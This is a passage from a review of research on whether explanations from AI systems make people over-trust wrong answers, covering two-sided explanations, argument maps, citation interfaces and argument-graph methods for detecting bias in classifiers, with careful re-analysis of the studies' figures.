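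The mere presence of text may even be enough to influence people. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of predictions about a household's electricity use, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges in place of human readers. Well-written explanations did not improve the judges' accuracy on any of five tasks. A comparison with placebo text suggested that the presence of text raised their confidence, regardless of its content. In one task, explanations made the judges less likely to notice when an unusual input had made a prediction unreliable. Because the judges were language models, the experiment shows at most that the idea is worth testing on people. The missed instruction in Spillner and colleagues' study is better evidence that people can be influenced by an explanation they haven't read closely.

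Apparent expertise also affects whether people trust wrong answers. Fan and colleagues varied the tone, evidence, reasoning and layout of their explanations. Wrong answers kept the most trust when the text resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone, citations or statistics, and the kind of reasoning readers would expect in that field. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants found evidence more credible because it contained numbers, even though the researchers had removed all information about its source. Extreme persuasion may have failed to increase reliance further in Marusich and colleagues' experiment because exaggeration doesn't sound expert.

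Agreement between apparently separate sources is another cue. Showing people the photo-based and detail-based verdicts on used cars increased their reliance on the AI when the verdicts agreed, but made no difference to their decisions when the verdicts disagreed. Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both cases, so it was no more likely to be right when the verdicts agreed.

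Fluency is probably the most familiar suggestion, but none of these experiments isolates it. Doing so would require comparing two explanations with the same content, length and apparent expertise, one well written and one clumsy. Almost everything a language model writes is fluent, so comparing different prompts doesn't settle the question.

A causal story might also make an answer seem more likely. Hahn and Tešić's review, covered in the first section, found that explaining why an event might happen raises people's confidence that it will. A loan officer who reads that missed payments "suggest growing financial strain" may find a default easier to imagine. Danry and colleagues' comparison of explanations with bare labels is consistent with this, and so is the weaker effect of invalid reasons. But they didn't compare causal stories with other kinds of reasons, so the effect could come from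 any content that looks relevant.

### When explanations do not increase overreliance

Warren and colleagues found no increase in overreliance in their claim-checking experiment. Each of 208 people judged eight claims with advice from a language model that was right about half of them. Everyone saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents the model had used. Some also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the model's uncertainty.

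| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

None of the differences in the first two rows is significant. People with an explanation checked clearly less of the evidence (last row), but their decisions were not measurably worse.

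Several features of this experiment made checking easy. The documents were one click away on the same page, and participants had up to five minutes for each claim. They also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so a participant who doubted the verdict did not have to commit to the opposite answer. The researchers added this choice because participants in early trials were asked whether the claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. A loan officer with a long queue of applications would have less time and would have to decide.

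Differences in how hard the advice is to check may explain much of the conflict between studies. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises a cost-benefit account in which explanations reduce overreliance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, an officer can check "Repayments take up half of the applicant's income, as the March bank statement shows" in a minute, but "The applicant's debts are too high" gives nothing specific to check. Most of the explanations in the experiments above gave reasons but no quick way to tell whether the answer was wrong. The next section examines whether arguments for and against an answer also help.

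Links to sources can make answers easier to check. The main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* gave people factual questions and answers from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the answers came with explanations and whether they came with links. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while sources made people more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Warren and colleagues point out that participants clicked the links only 22% to 28% of the time, and that the researchers had chosen pages with correct information. Links to poor or irrelevant pages might make wrong answers more credible without helping people detect the errors.

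Mistakes in an explanation can also alert the reader to a wrong answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in that experiment contradicted themselves, and Mishra and colleagues note that such contradictions reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. A participant in Warren and colleagues' study reported being able to "spot errors in the AI's logic" by reading the explanations. This protection depends on visible mistakes, so it may weaken as models become more consistent, and it fails if the explanation is coherent but wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people checking claims were overconfident in their wrong judgements, with an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

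Another option is to word explanations so that they reflect the model's uncertainty. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* reports that matching the language of explanations to the model's internal confidence made people better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that first-person expressions of doubt reduce reliance. But longer accounts of uncertainty can backfire, and some participants in Warren and colleagues' study found the ones they were given contradictory and confusing. The method also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which is often not the case.

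A bank could instead require officers to record their own decision before seeing the AI's. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which a design like this reduced overreliance more than a simple explanation did, although participants liked it less. In their own data, the longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it when the AI disagreed, so the rule could also make officers stick to their own bad decisions.

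## Whether structured or two-sided arguments help people judge

Most of the explanations in these experiments argued for the system's answer, so readers had to think of any objections themselves, but a system could supply those too. Rago points to a proposal called *evaluative AI*, in which the system offers several options with reasons for and against each instead of a single answer. A loan officer would weigh these reasons, and might find them easier to check in a diagram than in text. Researchers have recently tested both ideas on people.

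### Reasons for and against an exam answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested two-sided explanations on problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. They gave each participant, all high school graduates, eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

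There were five conditions, with 25 people in each. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace
- a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, which another model wrote afterwards
- a two-sided explanation, in which that model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

Palod and colleagues report each group's accuracy and its recall, which is the share of right answers that participants accepted. The share of wrong answers they accepted follows from these two figures. Because half the answers were right, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. So, in percentages,

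wrong answers accepted = recall + 100 − 2 × accuracy.

For the group that saw only the answer, this gives 60.9 + 100 − 107.6 = 53.3. The rates printed in the paper are within about a point of the ones calculated here.

| Shown with the answer | Accuracy (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | "False trust" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8 | 60.9 | 53.3 | 47.3 |
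| One-sided explanation | 58.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 | 43.9 |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4 | 76.0 | 55.2 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2 | 64.6 | 52.2 | 43.6 |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4 | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

One-sided explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, as persuasive explanations did in several earlier experiments. People who saw two-sided explanations accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation.

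Palod and colleagues found that people were 60.4% accurate whether they saw a two-sided explanation or the reasoning trace. In both groups, people accepted right answers about 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 8 points for people who saw only the answer. The first two groups differed in how readily they accepted answers in general. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only two-sided explanations really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

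The tie depends on the AI being right half the time, as with the loan officer in the previous section. If acceptance rates stayed the same but the model were right 75% of the time, accuracy would be about 68% with the trace and 64% with the two-sided explanation. If the model were right only 25% of the time, accuracy would be about 53% with the trace and 57% with the two-sided explanation. Two-sided explanations are therefore most attractive when the system is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

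The last column of the table shows the paper's main measure, "false trust", which is the share of the answers a participant accepted that were wrong. Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but in the table it was highest when people saw no explanation. The one-sided group accepted more wrong answers than the no-explanation group, but the number of right answers it accepted was higher by a larger proportion, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of the total. A better measure of overreliance is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which was highest with one-sided explanations.

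### What 25 people per condition can settle

Each group made about 200 judgements, about 100 of them on wrong answers, so the drop from 53% to 47% is about six judgements. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 14 percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Even the largest gap in the column, between one-sided and two-sided explanations, is within this margin.

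The choice of problems adds more uncertainty. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and R1 had answered two of those four incorrectly. Half of the judgements about wrong answers therefore concern the same two problems, and a counterargument that happened to work well on one of them could account for most of the effect.

The best-supported difference is that people accepted more right answers when they saw a trace or a one-sided explanation. Those increases of 14 to 15 points slightly exceed the margin of error, at least if the judgements are independent. An experiment would need roughly 240 people in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 53% to 47%. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests in their main text.

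They also divided the results by how well participants thought they knew each problem. Among those who said they might solve it with more time, accuracy was 64.0% with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with none. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 61.5% with two-sided explanations and 80.0% with none. Perhaps a list of possible mistakes makes people doubt what they know, but these subgroups are even smaller, so this is only an idea to test. For problems people said they couldn't solve, the reasoning trace did slightly better than the two-sided explanation on both accuracy and false trust.

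### What a counterargument adds

A model that has to argue against every answer will produce objections whether or not the answer is wrong. One of the exam problems is to evaluate an integral, and R1 correctly gave π²/4 − 2. The case in favour goes through the calculation. The case against lists mistakes that someone could make, such as calculating one part as −1 instead of 1, which would give π²/4 + 2, without any claim that R1 made them. R1 made none of these mistakes, but a reader who can't do the integral has no way to tell.

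This kind of objection gives the reader nothing specific to check, so it works only as a general warning. Two-sided explanations should help most if the model's objections are more specific when the answer is wrong, but Palod and colleagues did not measure whether they are.

Their results are very weak evidence that the objections did more than make people doubtful in general. Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11.5 points and of right answers by 7.3. General doubt would probably have reduced both by similar amounts, but the four-point difference is far too small to interpret in a study of this size. The two-sided explanations could also be twice as long, since the prompt allowed 250 words for each side. A fairer comparison would include a one-sided explanation of 500 words.

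Persuasive writing also sways people who see both sides. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical style moved human judges of AI debates 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

### Turning reasons into a map

Another way to help readers find weak points is to change the layout of the reasons and leave their content alone. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, built a system that shows a language model's reasons as an argument map. It works in two steps:

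1. GPT-5.4 receives a question and an answer and writes a map of the reasoning. The nodes are premises, intermediate conclusions and the final conclusion. The links are supports and objections, which differ in colour and line style. Harder questions get deeper maps, up to a limit on the number of nodes.
2. The model then shortens each statement to a few words, usually a subject, a relation and an object, such as "5am–6am", "walking toward", "Statue of Liberty". The full sentence appears when the reader points at the node.

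Readers can also open and close branches. Both features came from a design study in which ten people tried an early version and complained that diagrams full of whole sentences felt like "reading the text again" and that large diagrams were tiring to move around.

The maps have no base scores or strengths, so no program computes a verdict from them. They are also not records of how a model reached its answer. The researchers made flawed maps for testing by choosing a wrong answer at random and having the model argue for it.

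The maps that argued for wrong answers usually contained faults that a reader could in principle find. Two people checked 180 maps, including 60 for wrong answers. Of those 60, 17% left out an important piece of evidence, 43% contained false or invented evidence, and 50% drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence. The maps for right answers had almost none of these faults. In practice, faults may be harder to spot, because a model might argue more coherently for a wrong answer it reached itself than for one picked at random.

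### Verbal and visual problems

Wang and colleagues compared the maps with ordinary text in an experiment with 204 people. GPT-5.4 produced both versions from the same map, so they contained the same reasons. The text had headings and bullet points to make it easy to follow. About half the participants solved verbal puzzles, such as using a list of sightings at different times to work out when someone could have visited a park. The others solved visual puzzles, where they had to find the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing shape.

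For each of 15 puzzles, every participant gave an answer, read the reasoning without being told which answer to choose, and then answered again. The reasoning was wrong for five of the puzzles. The researchers tested which layout produced better *calibration*, meaning that people trust reasoning when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong. The table shows how results with maps differed from those with text, in percentage points.

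| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles only | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong reasoning | −14.4 | −19.9 | no significant change |
| Rejected wrong reasoning and found the right answer | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Rejected right reasoning | no significant change | – | +18.6 |
| Followed right or rejected wrong reasoning, overall | no significant change | +5.7 (not significant) | −16.5 |

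On verbal puzzles, maps helped people catch errors, and the benefit came from the hard puzzles. The overall score barely changed because only a third of the reasoning was wrong. A 14-point fall in those cases could change the overall score by at most about 5 points.

The likely reason is that a verbal puzzle breaks down into steps that a reader can check one at a time. For example, the reader can compare the claim in one node, that someone was at the water park from 6am to 7am, with the list of sightings, then check whether the next node follows. A faulty step is easier to notice in a map than in a paragraph.

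The maps made people worse at using the reasoning on both easy and hard visual puzzles. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maps don't suit the task, because to check a statement about a pattern of shapes, readers have to go back to the picture and hold it in mind while they work through an abstract diagram. Several participants asked for highlighting on the picture itself.

This can't be the full explanation, because the text version also described the pictures in words, and more than a quarter of its readers asked for visual overlays too. The shortened labels may have contributed. People spent 28 seconds on a visual puzzle with a map and 37 with text, so they may have skimmed the labels without opening the full sentences. Wang and colleagues think the maps made flawed reasoning look more credible than it was. But the results look more like confusion than persuasion, because the increase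 in people following wrong reasoning was not significant, while the increase in people rejecting right reasoning was large.

The benefit for verbal puzzles also depended on participants' *need for cognition*, which is how much they enjoy thinking hard. Maps reduced the rate of following wrong reasoning by 19.5 points among people who scored high, but made no reliable difference among people who scored low. Across both kinds of puzzle, people with higher scores also became more likely to reject right reasoning when they used maps.

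A loan file is mostly words and numbers, so it is closer to the verbal puzzles than the visual ones. But each puzzle has one right answer that follows from the facts, whereas a loan officer must weigh reasons for and against a loan. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to decisions that involve such trade-offs.

### What people prefer and what helps them

Participants tended to prefer the less useful layout. With verbal puzzles, they rated the maps lower than the text, by 0.76 points for satisfaction and 0.72 for usability. With visual puzzles, they rated the maps higher, by 0.74 points for satisfaction and 0.68 for helpfulness. They found the maps more demanding for both kinds of puzzle.

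Part of the dissatisfaction may come from seeing the AI's errors. One participant who used maps for the verbal puzzles wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic", and added that they then stopped trusting the AI. A company that chose its layout by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the layout that exposed its system's mistakes.

After each problem, Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Ranking the explanations by these ratings gave a different order from ranking them by usefulness.

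| Explanation | Called helpful (%) | Accuracy when called helpful (%) | Accuracy when called unhelpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 83.0 | 59.6 | 50.0 |
| Two-sided | 72.4 | 64.0 | 50.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5 | 55.8 | 66.7 |

People were most likely to call the one-sided explanation helpful, although a different model wrote it after R1 had answered. They were least likely to call the trace helpful. It was the only one of the four that R1 produced while working towards the answer, though even a trace may not faithfully show how R1 got there. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and were less accurate than when they found it unhelpful. Perceived helpfulness went with the largest gain in accuracy for the two-sided explanation. These results don't show that finding a trace helpful caused the errors,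 since people may call it helpful because they already believe the answer.

Making people more sceptical doesn't necessarily change what they do, either. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested an interface that splits a language model's answers and the scientific papers behind them into separate claims. It matches each claim in an answer to evidence in the papers, and marks unsupported claims and relevant claims that the answer leaves out. The researchers asked 26 people in research roles at NASA to each edit two language-model drafts about Mars missions, using PaperTrail for one and ordinary links to source passages for the other.

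Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary links (3.68 versus 4.22 on a seven-point scale) and rated PaperTrail as less usable. But they did not edit the drafts more. The similarity between the draft and the final text, where 1 means no changes, was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links. Participants had about 20 minutes for each text and did not know the papers well, so they may have noticed problems without having time to fix them. The similarity measure also counts changed words without showing whether the changes corrected errors, so someone who used PaperTrail to fix the one false claim in a draft would look almost as reliant on the draft as someone who changed nothing.

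### Arguments that doctors would not use with a colleague

Experts may have different standards from crowdworkers. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians to assess arguments about ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. There were three possible diagnoses: an epileptic seizure, a faint, or a seizure with psychological causes. A statistical model made the predictions, and a program put the features that mattered into one of three templates:

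- *Attribution*: because the patient has features A and B, the diagnosis is most likely X.
- *Counterfactual*: if A and B had been different, the diagnosis would most likely have been Y, with a similar sentence for Z.
- *Exclusion*: because of A and B, the doctor can probably rule out Y, with a similar sentence for Z.

The physicians rated attribution arguments the most understandable and plausible. Each argument mentioned only two features, and the physicians thought all three kinds left out important ones. Most also gave low scores when asked whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague, regardless of the template.

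This was true even though the physicians' own arguments partly resembled the templates. In the arguments they wrote before seeing the generated ones, the physicians often ruled out other diagnoses or listed symptoms. Their most common pattern, however, was to say that the case was typical of the diagnosis, which none of the templates could express. They also combined patterns, for example by calling a seizure typical and adding that nothing pointed to another diagnosis.

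In interviews afterwards, the physicians said they were reluctant mainly because they had no information about how reliable the predictions and explanations were, and because the arguments had the same form for every patient, however simple or ambiguous the case. Some wanted more detail, such as statistics about similar patients, while others worried that more information would overload them.

None of the templates included a reason against the predicted diagnosis. A counterfactual argument describes what would have changed the prediction, and an exclusion argument gives reasons against the alternatives, but neither includes the patient's symptoms that fit the prediction badly. The study therefore doesn't show what physicians would think of a two-sided argument.

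It also can't show whether the arguments would improve diagnoses. The physicians gave their own diagnosis before they read any arguments, and in eight of the ten cases every physician was right, which left hardly any room for improvement. Eight physicians from two hospitals are also too few to represent the profession, although Liedeker and colleagues consider their answers representative because of their expertise.

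One step in the method should have made the attribution arguments more plausible and less faithful. The program chose the two features that LIME ranked highest, but if medical experts had not listed a feature as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a lower-ranked one from the list. This filter partly explains the good plausibility ratings, but if the model had relied on something medically irrelevant, the physicians would have read a sensible argument that left it out.

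### Tables, text and conversation

Film recommendations are a gentler test, because the user is the authority on whether the system is right. Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues (2020), in *Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations*, built a recommender whose predictions form an argument graph. If someone liked *My Fair Lady*, for instance, this supports the claim that they like Audrey Hepburn, which in turn supports recommending *Breakfast at Tiffany's*. The researchers turned the graph into three kinds of explanation:

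- a table of up to three features with their predicted ratings, such as five stars for Audrey Hepburn and three for drama
- a short text that follows one chain of reasons from the recommendation back to a film the user or similar users had rated
- a conversation that reveals the same chain one step at a time, as the user asks for it

All three let the user dispute a reason. If a user says they dislike Audrey Hepburn, the predicted ratings of her other films that they haven't rated go down, and the researchers prove that such corrections always move predictions in the intended direction.

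Of 75 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 51 disagreed with at least one prediction about their taste and saw two of the three explanations. Before and after the first one, they chose from a list of descriptions of how the system worked. The share who chose the correct description rose significantly, as did trust, and no format was clearly better than the others. Their own sense of how well they understood the system did not change significantly, although the usual worry is that explanations make people feel they have learned something when they have not.

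The experiment had no group that answered the questions twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement may come from repetition. Only people who had just disagreed with the system saw explanations, and their trust rose after they learned why it had made what they considered a mistake. That may be reasonable if the explanation shows them how to correct the mistake, but the study did not test whether the extra trust was deserved.

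People slightly preferred the table to the text, and preferred the text to the conversation. Of the 19 people who had a conversation, 18 took at least two steps in it, so they weren't avoiding effort. Some said they would rather have all the information at once. Most people had a preference, but their preferences differed widely. *Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues, 2021) later found that people generally wanted more information but that tastes still varied.

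Rago takes this variety as a reason to build systems that can explain the same output in several formats, and expects preferences to matter even more when the stakes are high. Following users' preferences is sensible for films, where the main aim is to satisfy the user, but riskier for loans. A loan officer who could choose between a map and a written explanation might well choose the one that was more pleasant to read, and in Wang and colleagues' verbal puzzles, people missed more errors with the more pleasant format.

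## Using argument graphs to detect bias in a classifier

An explanation of why a bank refused one person a loan can't show whether the bank approves similar people of another race or sex. That requires comparing the applicant with others, which Ayoobi and colleagues do with an argument graph. Their method, ABIDE (from "argumentative bias detection by debate"), looks at how a classifier treats people who resemble a given individual, then weighs arguments about whether the classifier is biased against that individual's group. It needs only the classifier's inputs and decisions.

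### Success rates among similar people

The auditor names a protected group, such as women, and then selects a *neighbourhood*, a set of people similar to the individual. This could be the 100 people in the bank's records whose income, debts and other features are closest to the applicant's. A person "succeeds" if the classifier gives them the desirable outcome, here a loan.

ABIDE uses a local form of statistical parity, comparing the groups' success rates only within the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood is biased against the protected group if the other people in it have a higher success rate, and the size of the bias is the difference between the two rates.

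Comparing locally helps in two ways. An overall gap in approval rates between men and women may only reflect different incomes, and comparing people with similar incomes reduces that effect. Equal overall rates can also hide local gaps. For example, a bank might approve the same share of men and women while favouring men among low earners and women among high earners.

Suppose the bank has refused a woman, and her 100 closest neighbours are 40 women and 60 men. The classifier approved 12 of the women and 36 of the men, so the success rate is 0.30 for women and 0.60 for men, a local gap of 0.30.

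### Turning the rates into arguments

ABIDE represents this neighbourhood with four arguments.

| Argument | Base score | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Similar women succeed | 0.30 | Attacks "disadvantaged", supports "advantaged" |
| Similar men succeed | 0.60 | Supports "disadvantaged", attacks "advantaged" |
| Women are disadvantaged here | 0 | – |
| Women are advantaged here | 0 | – |

The last two arguments start at 0 because ABIDE treats a classifier as unbiased until there is evidence against it. Under DF-QuAD, the supporter of "disadvantaged" is stronger than its attacker by 0.30, so the argument rises from 0 to 0.30. The attacker of "advantaged" is stronger than its supporter, so that argument stays at 0.

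Ayoobi and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, the strength of "disadvantaged" always equals the local gap, so up to this point the graph only performs a subtraction. It becomes more useful when someone objects to the choice of neighbourhood.

### Three critical questions

In argumentation theory, critical questions are standard questions for testing a particular type of argument. ABIDE uses three for each neighbourhood. An unfavourable answer becomes an objection that attacks both "disadvantaged" and "advantaged".

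- *Is the neighbourhood large enough?* A few people may be exceptions. If the auditor wants at least α people and the neighbourhood has n, the objection has strength (α − n)/α, or 0 if n is at least α.
- *Did the auditor choose it without gaps?* Someone could pick individuals to prove a point. If two otherwise identical applicants earning €2,000 and €3,000 a month are in the neighbourhood, anyone in the data who matches them but earns €2,500 must be in it too. A neighbourhood that breaks this rule draws an objection of a fixed strength, which the auditor sets.
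- *Is it mixed enough?* If nearly everyone belongs to one group, the other group's success rate rests on very few people. ABIDE measures the mixture by its entropy, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the protected group's share. H is 1 for an even split and 0 if only one group is present. The objection has strength 1 − H/β, or 0 if H is at least β, a threshold that the auditor sets. (The paper prints "max" where this formula needs "min", which would stop the objection from ever rising above 0.)

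In the loan example, the entropy is 0.97, which is above the β of 0.9, so the neighbourhood is mixed enough. It also has no gaps, because it contains everyone within a certain distance of the applicant. Its size still has to be checked.

By the formula above, an auditor who wants 125 people raises a size objection of strength 0.2. This objection and the women's success rate both attack "disadvantaged". DF-QuAD combines the two attacks to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, so the strength of "disadvantaged" falls to 0.60 − 0.44 = 0.16. If the auditor wants 200 people, the objection has strength 0.5 and the combined attack is 0.65. This exceeds the support of 0.60, so the strength falls to 0.

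| People the auditor wants | Size objection | Combined attack | "Women are disadvantaged here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 125 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0 |

Under DF-QuAD, the same objection also weakens the evidence of bias more when the protected group's success rate is low. If the rates were 0.05 and 0.35, the gap would still be 0.30, but an objection of 0.2 would cut it to 0.11. With rates of 0.65 and 0.95, the same objection would cut the gap only to 0.23. Evidence of bias is therefore easiest to dismiss where the bank refuses almost every woman, although a gap of that size is no less certain there.

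### Combining neighbourhoods

The auditor can repeat the comparison with neighbourhoods of different sizes. A further argument, that the classifier is biased against women, starts at 0. Each neighbourhood's "disadvantaged" argument supports it, and each "advantaged" argument attacks it.

For example, "disadvantaged" might score 0.16 among the 100 closest people and 0.25 among the 200 closest, while "advantaged" scores 0.10 among the 50 closest. DF-QuAD combines the two "disadvantaged" scores, which support the claim of bias, into 1 − 0.84 × 0.75 = 0.37. It then subtracts the "advantaged" score, so the claim scores 0.37 − 0.10 = 0.27.

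This score is no longer a gap in success rates, and it can overstate the evidence. DF-QuAD treats the three neighbourhoods as separate reasons, even though the 50 closest people are also among the 100 closest, who are among the 200 closest. If each neighbourhood showed a gap of 0.30 and there were no objections, the claim of bias would score 0.66, partly because the 100 closest people would each count two or three times.

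The graph can also serve as the script for a debate. Ayoobi and colleagues give an example about whether a classifier is biased against African-American defendants, with parole as the desirable outcome. The case for bias is that, among 100 similar people, the success rate is 0.50 for African-Americans and 0.91 for everyone else. The reply is that African-Americans do better among the 10 closest people, at 0.74 against 0.58. (Ten people can't produce those exact rates, so the numbers can't be real counts.) This reply is set aside because the neighbourhood of 10 is too small and not mixed enough. Someone who disputes the finding of bias can at least see which comparison to challenge. The researchers leave software for such debates and tests with users to future work.

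### An older method that names a reason

ABIDE works only if the auditor names the right group. *Identifying Reasons for Bias* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) describes an earlier method that doesn't need a protected group to be named in advance. It starts with a person who was refused, finds the most similar people (five by default), and identifies which of the person's characteristics best accounts for the different decision.

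Each characteristic, such as "race: Black", is an argument with a base score of 1. If an approved neighbour differs from the refused person on a characteristic, all of that neighbour's characteristics attack it. The strength of each attack is the share of neighbours who have the attacking characteristic and differ on the one under attack. A characteristic's final strength is

1 / (1 + the sum of each attack's strength × its attacker's strength).

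The method gives the weakest characteristic as the reason for the refusal.

In Waller and colleagues' example, the classifier predicts whether people have high incomes and gives a negative prediction for a Black local government employee with a bachelor's degree. All five neighbours are white and receive positive predictions. Two of them have a different type of employer and three have a different level of education. The formula gives final strengths of about 0.48 for employer, 0.39 for education and 0.29 for race, so the method selects race, which has the lowest strength.

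The example includes no other Black person, so it contains no evidence about how the classifier treats Black people in general. The method looks for characteristics that approved neighbours lack, and most neighbours will lack a rare characteristic whether or not it affects the decision. The method may therefore attribute decisions to rare characteristics too often and to common ones not often enough.

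Waller and colleagues also tested the method on a planted bias. They gave everyone in a census dataset a random value of 0 or 1, and used a classifier that refused exactly those with 0. The method found this reason for 56.4% of the people refused. For the rest, all five neighbours had been refused too, so there was no difference in outcome to explain.

If the neighbours' values had been random, all five would have matched the refused person's value only about 3% of the time. But the planted value counted towards similarity, so people who shared it were more likely to be neighbours. With 15 neighbours, the method found the reason for 85.3%. An auditor can avoid this problem by leaving the protected feature out of the similarity measure.

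### Tests with planted biases

Ayoobi and colleagues compared ABIDE with the older method on three classifiers with known biases, using the same census data. One classifier refused all women and another refused all Black women. For the third, they trained an ordinary classifier and then changed its decisions to refusals for women whose neighbourhoods already showed a bias against women. The table shows the share of affected people that each method found using a single neighbourhood of 50 or 200 people.

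| Planted bias | ABIDE, 50 | ABIDE, 200 | Older method, 50 | Older method, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against all women | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Against Black women | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Against women in some neighbourhoods | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

When ABIDE combined neighbourhoods of 50, 100 and 200 people, it made no mistakes on any of the classifiers. It was also much faster than the older method, because its graphs are smaller. With neighbourhoods of 200, the tests on the first and third classifiers took about 4 to 5 seconds with ABIDE and 97 seconds with the older method.

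These results are less impressive than they look. Refusing every woman is a far cruder bias than most real ones. The third test is close to circular, because the researchers chose whom the classifier would be biased against using a local gap in success rates, which is also what ABIDE measures.

The older method's complete failure on the second classifier is more informative. Ayoobi and colleagues explain that the method checks for bias against single features, not combinations. It may still have identified race or sex alone for some of these women, which would be half right. Its reported accuracy was also zero, but even a method that never flagged anyone would be right about everyone the classifier treated fairly. The test therefore probably included almost only Black women, in which case it provides little evidence about false alarms.

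To see why combinations matter, suppose a neighbourhood contains 10 Black women, 10 Black men, 40 white women and 40 white men, and the classifier refuses only the Black women.

| Group tested | Success rate in the group | Success rate of everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Black people | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Black women | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Testing sex and race separately understates the bias and wrongly suggests that it affects white women and Black men. But Black women are only a tenth of the neighbourhood, so testing them directly triggers a mixture objection. With β at 0.9, that objection has strength 0.48 and lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.52, even though the classifier refused every Black woman in the neighbourhood.

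The distinction also matters in law. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, distinguish *multiple* discrimination, where someone suffers discrimination both as a woman and as a Black person, from *intersectional* discrimination, where she suffers it as a Black woman. They report that EU law recognises only multiple discrimination. In their experiments, tests for multiple discrimination did not capture intersectional discrimination.

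### The COMPAS data and ChatGPT-4o

COMPAS is a tool used in the United States to predict whether defendants will reoffend. As Waller and colleagues recount, a 2016 analysis found that COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The data from that analysis became a standard test for fairness research.

Ayoobi and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on these data and applied both methods to 1,000 randomly chosen people. The results therefore concern their own classifier, not the COMPAS tool. They also asked ChatGPT-4o, which had no special training on the data, to make the prediction from people's details. The table shows how many people each method flagged as victims of bias against their group.

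| Group | Logistic regression, older method | Logistic regression, ABIDE | ChatGPT-4o, older method | ChatGPT-4o, ABIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 2 | 77 | 0 | 129 |
| Caucasian | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Hispanic | 26 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Asian | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Native American | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Other race | 11 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Women | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The older method's results fit its tendency to single out rare characteristics. African-Americans are the largest group in the data, so an African-American defendant's neighbours will often be African-American too, and race will seldom set the defendant apart. Native Americans and Asians are rare in the data, so race will often set them apart from their neighbours.

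ABIDE's 77 cases against the older method's 2 don't show that ABIDE detects bias better, because nobody knows which of these people the classifier treated unfairly. If it was biased against all 77, ABIDE found 75 cases that the older method missed, but if it was biased against only the older method's two, ABIDE raised at least 75 false alarms. Ayoobi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth here and only compare the numbers of cases.

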